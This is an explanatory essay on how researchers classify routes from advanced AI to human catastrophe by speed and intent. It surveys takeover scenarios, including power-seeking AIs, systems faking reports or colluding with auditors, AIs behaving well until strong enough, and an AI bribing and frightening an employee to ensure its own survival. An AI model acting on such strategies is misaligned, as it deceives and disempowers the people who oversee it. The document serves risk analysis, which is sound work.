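# Speed and intent in the routes from advanced AI to human catastrophe

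## What makes a catastrophe fast or slow, intended or unintended

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about machines coming to dominate people, and then through Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s.

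People who take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously describe quite different disasters. In some accounts, an AI system deliberately seizes control of the world within days. In others, people gradually hand decisions to AI over decades until nothing important depends on humans, without any AI having planned it. In still others, smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. Much of the disagreement concerns speed and intent, but two writers who predict a "slow" catastrophe may mean different things by the word, and an AI can intend one part of a disaster without intending the rest.

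### Extinction and disempowerment

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His *Existential Risk* (2013) adds "premature" before "extinction". The addition matters because, as Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will go extinct eventually anyway, if only because the universe will run down.

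Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks extinction alone makes too narrow a definition. A nuclear war might leave the survivors at subsistence level for good. A totalitarian regime with advanced technology might take permanent control of the world and make most future lives miserable. Neither event kills everyone, and either could be about as bad as if it had. So Greaves uses extinction as a measuring rod. Let V be the value of humanity's future, C the event in question, and X immediate and painless extinction. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

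E[V] − E_C[V] > α × (E[V] − E_X[V])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future before the event, E_C[V] and E_X[V] are the expected values that would remain after C and X, and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too. The condition is that the event destroys most of the expected value that extinction would destroy. This comparison with extinction works only for someone who thinks early extinction would be enormously bad, and Greaves acknowledges that some views in population ethics do not clearly support that.

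Disempowerment is people's loss of effective influence over what happens to them, whether or not they survive. It overlaps with existential catastrophe, but neither implies the other. Greaves allows that other beings, even artificial ones, could replace humans without catastrophe if the successors' lives went well enough. An AI takeover could also leave many people alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, the chance of literal human extinction is about 25% and the expected death toll is about half of the people alive at the time.

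These are rough guesses, as their author says, and they rest mostly on how little the AIs would give up by keeping humans alive. Doing so would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for human survival might be enough. One reader replied that the chance of AIs having even that faint a preference was at most 10–15%. Both sides agree about the takeover but disagree about what follows it, so predicting an AI takeover doesn't necessarily mean predicting that humans will die.

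### What the clock is timing

Takeoff is the growth of AI ability from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the AI itself supplies most of the effort, every gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

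Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require measuring intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with a recent rate of around 3%. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched the historical record for times when output doubled in n years without first having doubled in 4n years. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, one of them around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution was "slow" by this standard.

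Bostrom and Christiano label takeoff speeds differently, so a five-year takeoff is moderate for Bostrom but may well be slow for Christiano. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be fast by historical standards. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, quotes him comparing it to the Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster.

The test also gives an odd result near its boundary, where perfectly steady AI progress can narrowly fail to count as a slow takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives an example in which AI labour substitutes perfectly for human labour, human output stays fixed at 1, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so the economy fell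 just short of doubling over those four years.

The test measures how quickly AI affects the economy, which can differ from how quickly its abilities grow. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) therefore separates capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very able systems out of the economy and ease only over decades, so that abilities grow quickly while their effects arrive slowly. The impact could also be sudden even if abilities grew gradually, because rules might keep AI's economic effect close to zero until a misaligned system forcibly disempowers humanity.

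Davidson measures the speed of capability gains mostly by counting the years between when AI could readily do a fifth of all cognitive work and when it could do all of it. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. To measure the speed of impact, Davidson turns Christiano's yes-or-no test into a scale by dividing each doubling time of world output by the next one. A ratio of 4 or more is fast, and a ratio of 2 or less is slow. All five doublings since 1913 had ratios below 2.

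Timelines and continuity are easy to confuse with takeoff speed. Timelines concern how long it will be until advanced AI arrives, whereas takeoff begins once it has arrived. Continuity, in CeSIA's account, concerns how surprising progress is, so very rapid progress is continuous if it follows a predictable curve, and slow progress is discontinuous if it comes in unexpected jumps. Takeoff speed matters to forecasters of catastrophe largely because it affects everyone else's chances of preventing one. In Davidson's analysis, a faster takeoff leaves less time for warning shots, which are smaller accidents that show the danger while people can still avert it. It also makes one actor more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

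Onset describes the disaster itself. It runs from the first noticeable harm to the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, contrasts a decisive risk, in which an abrupt large-scale event does the damage, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes irreversible collapse. An accumulative catastrophe has a long onset but may end very suddenly, so "gradual" describes only part of it.

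The point of no return may pass without any visible sign. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this is the date that should matter to people trying to reduce the risk, and that it might fall years before the world economy has doubled in a four-year period or anyone has deployed a superhuman AI. The time from that point to the final outcome can be very long. In Greaves's case Secret lock-in, a dictatorship takes over the world and powerful AI makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows it is permanent. Everyone else organises resistance and rationally keeps hoping, perhaps for the rest of human history. Greaves judges that the catastrophe happened on the day of the takeover. If people later discovered the truth, the discovery would be evidence of that catastrophe rather than a further one.

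The intervals vary independently. AI abilities might grow for thirty years, a rogue system might then take control in an afternoon, and people might live on under it for centuries. Whether that counts as a fast catastrophe depends on which interval the speaker means.

### Misalignment, proxy goals and power-seeking

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers or users didn't want. One common cause is a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what people want. For example, a city can count reported crimes more easily than all the crimes committed, but an AI that learns to lower the count may do so by discouraging people from reporting crimes.

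Misalignment can also arise when the measure is fine but the system learns the wrong lesson from it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) discusses an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run there, and when researchers moved the coin, it ignored the coin and still ran to the right-hand end.

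That agent was misaligned but harmless. A capable system with the wrong aim becomes a serious worry when it also seeks power, acquiring resources or influence because they help with almost any aim. Kasirzadeh sets out two of Bostrom's theses that support this worry. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very able system need not have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill people, without malice, to stop them from switching it off or to use the material in their bodies.

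### Ends, means and side effects

An AI could cause the same catastrophe with different kinds of intent, or with none. Suppose a city's people die because their water runs out. If an AI wanted them dead for its own satisfaction, their deaths are an *end*. If it killed them because they were about to switch it off, their deaths are a *means*. It might instead have diverted the river to cool its data centres, knowing that people would die, which makes the deaths a *foreseen side effect*. If it misjudged how much water the river held, the deaths are an *unforeseen accident*. Or a thousand AI systems, each running one farm or factory, might each have drawn a little more water than the year before, making the dry river a *joint result* that no single system aimed at.

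A forecast depends heavily on whether the forecaster has in mind killing as a side effect, a means or an end. Redwood Research guesses that the chance of extinction after a takeover is 25%, and most of that comes from killing as a side effect. Industrial expansion that kills people as a by-product contributes about 15 percentage points, killing to win or keep power about 5, and AIs that actively want people dead about 4.

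Lawyers have long disagreed about whether intent includes side effects. Direct intent covers only the outcomes a person wanted, as ends or as means, while indirect intent also covers the almost certain side effects of what the person wanted. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on the aircraft does not need the passengers to die, so they intend the deaths only indirectly. Two people who agree on every fact about a future AI could disagree about whether it "intended" to kill anyone because one of them uses the wider notion.

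### A test for intent

Ward and colleagues define direct intent precisely enough to apply the concept to machines. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their first example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the money without the fire, he would have no reason to light it, so he intended to get the money. He would still want the fire even if the car were guaranteed to be wrecked anyway, so he did not intend to wreck it.

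People often act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone, as when Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to cut her tax bill. The definition of intent therefore allows a set of outcomes to supply the reason jointly, provided that no smaller set would be enough. Intent also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, loses control of the car from nerves and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he believed the pedestrian was somebody else.

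In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ another it could have followed, U the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes that includes the one at issue. The agent intends the outcome if, for some π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

and if no smaller set than Y satisfies the inequality. The full definition also limits the circumstances in which Y stays fixed, so that lucky coincidences do not count as intended.

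Suppose an AI disables its operators to avoid shutdown and afterwards uses up the water that people need to live. The formal model handles one decision at a time, so the test has to be run twice. For the first decision, suppose the AI's project is worth 10 to it if it keeps running and 0 if the operators switch it off, which they will do unless it disables them. Disabling them yields 10 and leaving them alone yields 0. If the operators could not switch it off whatever the AI did, leaving them alone would also yield 10. The inequality holds, so the AI intends the operators' loss of control as a means to the project it values.

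The same test applies to the water. Using it to cool machines is worth 5 to the AI, and leaving it is worth 0. If people were going to die anyway, leaving the water would still be worth 0 because the machines would overheat, so the deaths fail the test. If the cooling came from somewhere else, leaving the water would be worth 5, so cooling passes. Cooling and deaths together would also satisfy the inequality, but cooling does so alone, so the rule about smaller sets excludes the deaths. This AI therefore took power on purpose and killed everyone as a side effect.

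The second verdict would reverse if the survivors could regroup and cut off the machines' electricity. Their deaths would then protect something the AI values, so it could have a reason to cause them. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. Whether a power-seeking AI would intend to kill people therefore depends partly on whether they remain a threat to it after it has taken power.

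The test classes both foreseen side effects and unforeseen accidents as "not intended", so telling them apart requires asking separately what the AI believed. It also treats joint results a little strangely. By its definition, an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that would occur whatever it did. If the river will run dry regardless of what any one of the thousand systems does, none of them intends it, even one that prefers that outcome.

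In practice, nobody can look up an AI's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test of intent. They guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. The CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level even when a coin was directly in front of it, so it had not been trying to get the coin.

But the method can mislead. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive. It refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it and named the explosive in English. Taken at face value, the change implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make the explosive. But the model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it. Or the plain mention of an explosive may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful, in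 which case the teaching may have been intentional after all.

### When a person gives the order

Suppose a general orders an AI to poison a city's water supply, and it obeys. The deaths pass the test for intent, because if they were certain to happen anyway, the AI could carry out its order by doing nothing. It intends them as a means of doing what it was told. Yet it has not gone against its user's wishes, and making it more faithful to its user would only make it carry out such orders more reliably.

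When people intend a catastrophe and use AI to cause it, the case is usually called misuse. Redwood Research separates misuse from misalignment by counting an AI as misaligned only if it seriously defies its developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls it. The dictators in Greaves's Secret lock-in are a case of misuse, since their AI may work exactly as they wish and the intent behind the catastrophe is theirs.

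## How researchers have classified the routes to catastrophe

There are now so many lists of the ways AI could do harm that researchers have begun compiling them. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. They complain that the same word may describe different problems, and that one problem may go by several names. "Timing" and "intent" are examples of words whose meaning varies. In several schemes, timing means the stage at which a fault arose, and intent means the intent of the people who built or used the system.

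### Sorting by outcome

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorts disasters by their outcome for humanity. A *bang* is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate. In a *crunch*, human life goes on but humanity never develops into "posthumanity", a civilisation with abilities far beyond present human ones. In a *shriek*, posthumanity develops but realises only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

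Speed is part of the definition of bangs and whimpers, but not of the other two categories. Intent doesn't affect the category, and one cause can lead to catastrophes in several categories. Badly programmed superintelligence counts as a bang when it turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem and kills the person who asked, and as a shriek when it takes over and puts its faulty goals into effect. Slow extinction has no obvious place. If machines took over the economy and people starved over several decades, the disaster would be too slow to be a bang, and it would be a whimper only if the machines counted as a posthuman civilisation.

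Bostrom notes that a slow disaster can have an early point of no return. A whimper might take a very long time to play out, but near-term choices could make it inevitable, and the only feasible way to avoid it may be to stop the process from starting.

### When and why an AI became dangerous

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classifies the causes of dangerous AI. His grid has two stages, before and after deployment, and four sources of danger: deliberate human action, human mistakes, the environment, and the AI's self-modification. A hacker flipping a sign in a medical AI's objective, so that it maximises cancer cases, would be a deliberate cause after deployment, while a cosmic ray flipping a crucial bit in the hardware would be an environmental cause at the same stage.

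The grid leaves out speed. A system with a fault from before deployment might seize power in an afternoon or contribute to a decline over thirty years. Yampolskiy also concedes that most of the problems he lists fit several cells. He worries most about AI that people make malevolent on purpose, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault. He thinks the film plot in which an AI becomes self-aware and rebels is probably the least likely path.

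The causal taxonomy in *The AI risk repository* (2024), the earlier version of Slattery and colleagues' work, started from this grid. The current version, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. It counts any expected outcome of pursuing a goal as intentional, including foreseen side effects, which Ward and colleagues' direct-intent test excludes.

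The repository also sorts risks by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. An AI takeover fits fairly neatly into the subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, while the gradual loss of human influence is spread across the subdomains for loss of human agency, concentration of power, the devaluation of human effort and competitive dynamics. The repository is useful for checking whether a list has missed a contributing risk, but it catalogues risks separately and so doesn't show the sequence of causes that makes up a route.

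### Accident, misuse and structure

Policy discussions have usually divided AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which somebody uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both categories describe only the last step in a chain of causes. One of their examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

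Zwetsloot and Dafoe call causes of this kind *structural*, because changing one person's behaviour would not greatly lower the risk. A kinder user might prevent misuse and a more careful engineer might prevent an accident, but where the incentives are bad enough, someone else will take the same risk. AI could even make nuclear war more likely without being used in it. If a government feared that a rival could use AI to find its missiles and submarines, it would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis.

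The three categories do not depend on the AI's own aims. A self-driving car that misreads the road and an AI that plots against its developers both count as accidents because their behavior is unintended, even though they call for very different precautions.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, rejects the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He argues that "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, which hardly anyone wants, while "accident" suggests bad luck, even though developers may have knowingly accepted some risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger thinks much of the danger comes from this kind of negligence, which falls between the two categories. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people do get blamed for accidents, as Boeing was over the 737 MAX,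 and that "structural" is the word that suggests nobody was at fault.

This dispute is partly about connotations, but some cases fit neither word on any reading. Suppose two countries each order an AI to win a war, and the fighting kills everyone. Both systems did what their operators asked, and neither government wanted human extinction.

### Whose fault, and whose intent

Critch and Russell (2023) give negligence its own category in *TASRA*. They sort large-scale harms with a series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If no group is, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. An example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes.

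If there is an accountable group, the answer depends on what its members expected:

- They expected no major effect on society (Type 2, "bigger than expected").
- They expected a major effect but no substantial risk (Type 3, "worse than expected").
- They saw the risk and went ahead without meaning harm (Type 4, wilful indifference).
- They meant harm, as criminals (Type 5) or on behalf of a state (Type 6).

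Krueger's reckless developers belong in Type 4. Type 1 fills what Critch and Russell see as a gap in Yampolskiy's grid, which assumes that an AI's creators share one intention. The scheme covers every large-scale harm, though Critch and Russell admit that this alone proves little, since sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

All the questions are about people, however. An AI that deceived its makers and took over the world would be Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what its makers had foreseen. So it could be in the same category as an email assistant that makes its users anxious, one of Critch and Russell's examples of Type 3.

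A later scheme includes the AI's intent, but only its intent to kill. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify events that kill all or almost all humans. They separate unintentional cases from those in which states, institutions, individuals or AI systems meant to kill. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates, one of the slowest routes, arguing that killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

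Critch and Tsimerman also define intent broadly. By analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, they count the whole event as intentional if someone means to kill a few people and almost everyone dies as a result. In their story about states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines, and the retaliation escalates until almost everyone is dead. They classify this as intentional killing by states, although under the direct-intent test nobody intended extinction, and no AI sought power. The story illustrates how AI systems could cause an abrupt catastrophe without the plotting that people often associate with one.

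### Active, passive, sudden and gradual loss of control

The first International AI Safety Report, written by a large international panel and published in January 2025, divided loss of control into two kinds. In *active* loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In *passive* loss of control, people stop meaningfully overseeing AI systems because they trust the systems or can't keep up with them. This distinction is close to the one between intended and unintended AI takeover, although "active" describes how the AI behaves rather than why.

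The 2026 International AI Safety Report discusses loss of control under malfunctions. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes these scenarios as ones in which AI operates outside anyone's control, perhaps after developing the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report also treats threats to human autonomy as a systemic risk, alongside effects on jobs. Passive loss of control, in which people hand their decisions to AI that works exactly as designed, is hard to describe as a malfunction, so it probably belongs partly under each heading.

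*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes an older scheme by Turchin and Denkenberger with two axes. The first is the level of the AI, which may be narrow, young or mature. The second is agency, which may belong to humans, to the AI, to a human and an AI in relation to each other, to many agents, or to nobody. The level of the AI is a rough substitute for timing, because a narrow system could contribute to a disaster long before any takeoff. The agency axis covers disasters planned by an AI as well as those nobody planned, and few of the other schemes cover both.

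Chin's own scheme has seven dimensions. Chin uses them to score six catastrophic risks, two of which are sudden and gradual loss of control.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or unintended harm | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Competent | Variable |
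| Entity | Humans, AI or both as the source | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or many | One | Many |
| Linearity | Direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to outsiders too | Those involved | Those involved |
| Order | Direct or knock-on effect | Direct | Variable |

In a summary elsewhere in the paper, Chin scores gradual loss as "competent" and as a direct effect, so two of these entries are unsettled. The scores for reach are also odd, because Chin's example of sudden loss ends in human extinction, and most of the victims would have had nothing to do with the AI.

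None of the seven dimensions measures speed, although two of the risks, sudden and gradual loss, are named for it. Chin's scores for these two differ mostly in the number of agents and whether there is feedback between them. But several AI systems could take over quickly, and one could do it slowly. Following Kasirzadeh, Chin also defines gradual loss as an accumulation of disruptions, but illustrates it with gradual disempowerment, in which AI displaces people from the economy. Accumulated disruptions break society, whereas AI could displace people while society runs very smoothly.

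### Seven takeover scenarios

In 2021, two researchers looked more closely at how an AI takeover could happen. They compared seven published stories of takeover and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart.

The first variable is speed, or whether AI abilities jump much faster than past progress would suggest. CeSIA's textbook calls this continuity rather than takeoff speed, so a "slow" scenario can still involve progress far quicker than today's. The second is whether one AI takes over or many do. The third is the type of misalignment. An AI is *outer misaligned* if its developers trained it on the wrong objective and it learned that objective faithfully. It is *inner misaligned* if it learned a goal other than the one it was trained on, as the CoinRun agent did.

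Two of the stories involve a sudden jump in capability. In the "brain in a box" scenario, familiar from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one system, whether outer- or inner-misaligned, becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes over. In Critch's Flash Economy, several outer-misaligned systems make the jump together over some months and divide the world's industries among themselves.

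The other five scenarios have no jump. Three involve many outer-misaligned systems: part 1 of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, his *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, and the Production Web, in which fully automated companies trade mainly with one another. Part 2 of *What failure looks like* involves many inner-misaligned systems that seek influence. In Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff* story, many AI systems spread through the economy until one of them buys enough hardware to pull ahead and defeat the rest.

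The comparison covers only takeovers by capable, goal-directed AI, so it excludes war and human misuse. Its definition of takeover includes any outcome in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions, whether or not they sought that position.

### Cruder goals and earlier endings

According to the comparison, the cruder the proxy goal, the earlier the point of no return comes and the more warning shots people get along the way, other things being equal.

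On this reasoning, an AI learns to make the measurements used in its training look good. Suppose an AI runs a chemical works that is poisoning a town's water. If its training rewarded clean water samples, healthy residents and satisfied inspectors, it must either fix the leak or fake all of those records consistently, which takes great ability. If its training rewarded only approval of its reports, it has to fool whoever reads them. If its training rewarded only tonnes produced, the leak doesn't count against it, and it only has to become strong enough that nobody can shut the works down. An AI with a cruder goal needs less ability to benefit from taking control, so it can do so sooner.

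Warning shots also depend on what the AI is rewarded for. An AI rewarded only for tonnage has no reason to prevent or hide a leak, so people see the damage while they can still act. An AI with a wider set of targets avoids most visible accidents until it can fake all the evidence people would see.

Part 1 of *What failure looks like* has the widest window of the three outer-misaligned stories, *Another alignment failure story* a smaller one, and the Production Web the narrowest. The researchers guessed that there was perhaps a 50:50 chance that the AIs in the first would leave some humans alone. They thought extinction was the only likely outcome in the Production Web, because keeping people alive would eventually get in the way of production. They also noted that if a crude goal gives people more warnings, something must explain why they carry on regardless, so the Production Web requires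 especially strong competitive pressure.

The claim about the point of no return is fairly convincing as a comparison of how capable an AI must be. It also applies to part 2 of *What failure looks like*, where the systems don't have to keep measurements looking good once people can no longer take back control. The point of no return would then come even sooner, especially if the systems had similar goals or cooperated well.

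The claim about warning shots is weaker, because it assumes that developers deploy systems too short-sighted to see that accidents will get them switched off. In one of Christiano's examples, a factory AI colludes with its auditors and reports excellent results that aren't backed by any revenue. A more far-sighted AI would expect to be caught eventually, so it would behave well until it was much stronger. Punishing each fraud when it is discovered could also reduce the number of warnings, by removing the clumsy frauds and leaving the ones that nobody detects. Systems like those in part 2 of *What failure looks like*, which obey early on to gain influence, could have very crude goals and still give very little warning.

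Not every accident works as a warning. AI advisers that mislead politicians, or autonomous weapons that malfunction, might damage trust and institutions so much that people become less able to prevent the next failure.

### Placing the routes by speed and intent

The table below classifies the seven takeover stories, accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment by takeoff speed and intent. Takeoff speeds for the seven stories follow the 2021 comparison, and intent means the AI's direct intent.

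| Route | Takeoff | Onset | Intent toward takeover | Intent toward human death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | Very short or none | Yes, as a means | Varies: means or side effect |
| Flash Economy | Sudden jump, over months | None: control goes before harm shows | Yes, as a means | No: side effect |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | No jump | Long, with no clear end | No: joint result | No: some people may survive |
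| *Another alignment failure story* | No jump, but accelerating | Long, with early accidents | Yes, as a means | Yes, as a means, where people die |
| Production Web | No jump | Long and hard to notice | No: joint result | No: side effect |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | No jump | Short, during a crisis | Yes, as a means | Only if people resist |
| *Soft takeoff* | No jump, but fast | Probably short | Yes, as a means | Not specified |
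| Accumulative risk | Any, or none | Long, with a sudden collapse | None needed | None needed |
| Gradual disempowerment | Usually no jump | Long | No: joint result | No: side effect, if it happens |

The Flash Economy and the Production Web are the hardest pair to justify separating. The 2021 comparison treats the Flash Economy as roughly a faster version of the Production Web, and both end with machines using up the land, water and oxygen that people need. But the systems in the Flash Economy agree to divide up the Earth and space, shape the news to keep people content, and defend their facilities. Much of that effort would be pointless if people were certain to lose control anyway, so by the direct-intent test these systems intend the takeover as a means.

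In Critch and Russell's version of the Production Web story, each automated company seeks profit, size and market share by trading with the fastest partners. It would do so whether or not people kept control, and no single company's choices determine whether they do, so the takeover results from the companies' combined actions. The story would be classified differently if the companies began to coordinate against a shutdown, and it allows for military conflict near the end.

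The length of the Flash Economy's onset is also debatable. In the first year, people get free housing and food. By the second, they depend on the machines and can no longer oppose them. The shortages come later, so there is no onset if it is measured from the first noticeable harm. If growing dependence counts as a harm in itself, the onset lasts a year or two.

Part 1 of *What failure looks like* is a mixed case on intent. An AI that keeps reported crime low by discouraging complaints intends to mislead the police, but it need not aim to remove humanity from power. The overall loss of control comes from many such systems working at once. In *Another alignment failure story*, by contrast, control over people directly serves the systems' goal. They eventually seize the sensors and kill or disempower anyone who might interfere, because that is the surest way to keep the measurements perfect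 permanently.

In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, ends and means are hard to separate. During training, an AI might pick up the goal of avoiding shutdown. People's loss of the power to shut it down is then nearly the same thing as the goal. The table lists this loss as a means because the AI's goal would be met just as well if people kept that power and could be relied on never to use it.

The two intent columns are worth keeping separate because they often differ. An AI can seek control without caring whether anyone dies. Takeoff is a poor guide to intent, since intended takeovers appear both with and without a sudden jump in AI ability. Both stories with a jump involve an intended takeover, but that may only reflect which stories people have chosen to write. Automated drone fleets, for example, could escalate a war within hours without seeking power, whether or not there had been a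 jump.

### Where the routes run together

A serious practical objection to these categories is that sorting by intent is much harder during real events than in a written scenario, because several of the routes begin in the same way. In all five of the stories without a jump, useful AI spreads through companies and governments, and people come to depend on it. An observer at that stage couldn't tell whether the world was heading for the Production Web or for part 2 of *What failure looks like*, because the two differ in their systems' goals, and the systems in part 2 have a strong incentive to behave well.

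A single catastrophe can also span several categories. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of intentional killing by AI, people first hand over more and more decisions to AI-run companies that serve them well. Then a social media AI, trying to ensure its own survival, bribes and frightens an employee into copying a more general system, and seizes the internet. A war kills a large share of humanity. The survivors live pleasantly under AI rule until the machines no longer need them and start using living things, including humans, as fuel and building material. The story combines gradual delegation, a sudden and deliberate takeover, a period of disempowerment, and extinction. Critch and Tsimerman classify it by who intended to kill, so their category doesn't capture the delegation that made the rest possible.

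One route may also set off another. Chin describes an AI race that leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system, so that misuse, geopolitical rivalry and weapons failure all contribute to one disaster. Or a would-be dictator might build an AI to seize power and find that it doesn't obey its orders. This attempted misuse would end in an AI takeover, which would look much the same if the developer had meant well.

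These objections count against treating the categories as separate and adding up their probabilities. Classification can still be useful because different features of a route call for different safeguards, and Chin matches safeguards to features rather than to whole scenarios. Deliberate misuse calls for checks on customers and protection against theft of the model, while unintended harm calls for investigating incidents and holding people accountable. Dangerous competence calls for tests of what a model can do. Where many systems interact, someone has to map the interactions, since testing each system alone could miss the problem. Chains of feedback call for methods that analyse the whole system.

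The features also affect where in the chain people can intervene. For sudden loss of control, Chin puts most of the effort early, in measures such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research. Once such a system is acting in the world, people may be able to do little about it. For gradual loss, stopping early is difficult because people have good reasons to want the generally capable AI that poses the hazard. Most of the work comes later, in managing how AI enters the economy and ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. People who don't yet know which kind of loss to expect have reason to prepare for both, and they would need to take the early measures before finding out.

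## The view that AI will seize control on purpose

The best-known prediction of AI catastrophe is that a system with the wrong goals will deliberately take power from people, because power would help it achieve those goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with ordinary technological disasters such as nuclear accidents, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would try to get past the people who wanted to stop it, and it might be a better strategist than they were.

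People who expect an intended takeover disagree about how it would happen. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the main proponents of a quick version, in which one system becomes far more capable than humanity and overpowers it. In Paul Christiano's slower version, many AI systems work usefully across the economy for years, then turn on people together when a crisis gives them the chance.

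### Why almost any goal could be a reason to take power

The quick version of this view starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines, for example, an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system need not realise that its aim is pointless, because by intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would act on, a system could plan superbly without being able to grasp them. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan very well, for example by moving painful dental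 appointments to Tuesdays.

The thesis is only about what is possible. It gives a reason not to count on intelligence to make an AI's goals good, but no reason to think they will be bad.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones. The sand counter has a reason to keep running, because it can't finish the job if somebody switches it off. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because the sand would go uncounted if its developers gave it a new one. More sensors and computers would make the count more reliable, so it has a reason to acquire them too. Bostrom thinks that for software, protecting the goal matters more than survival, because if one copy disappears, another with the same goal can carry on.

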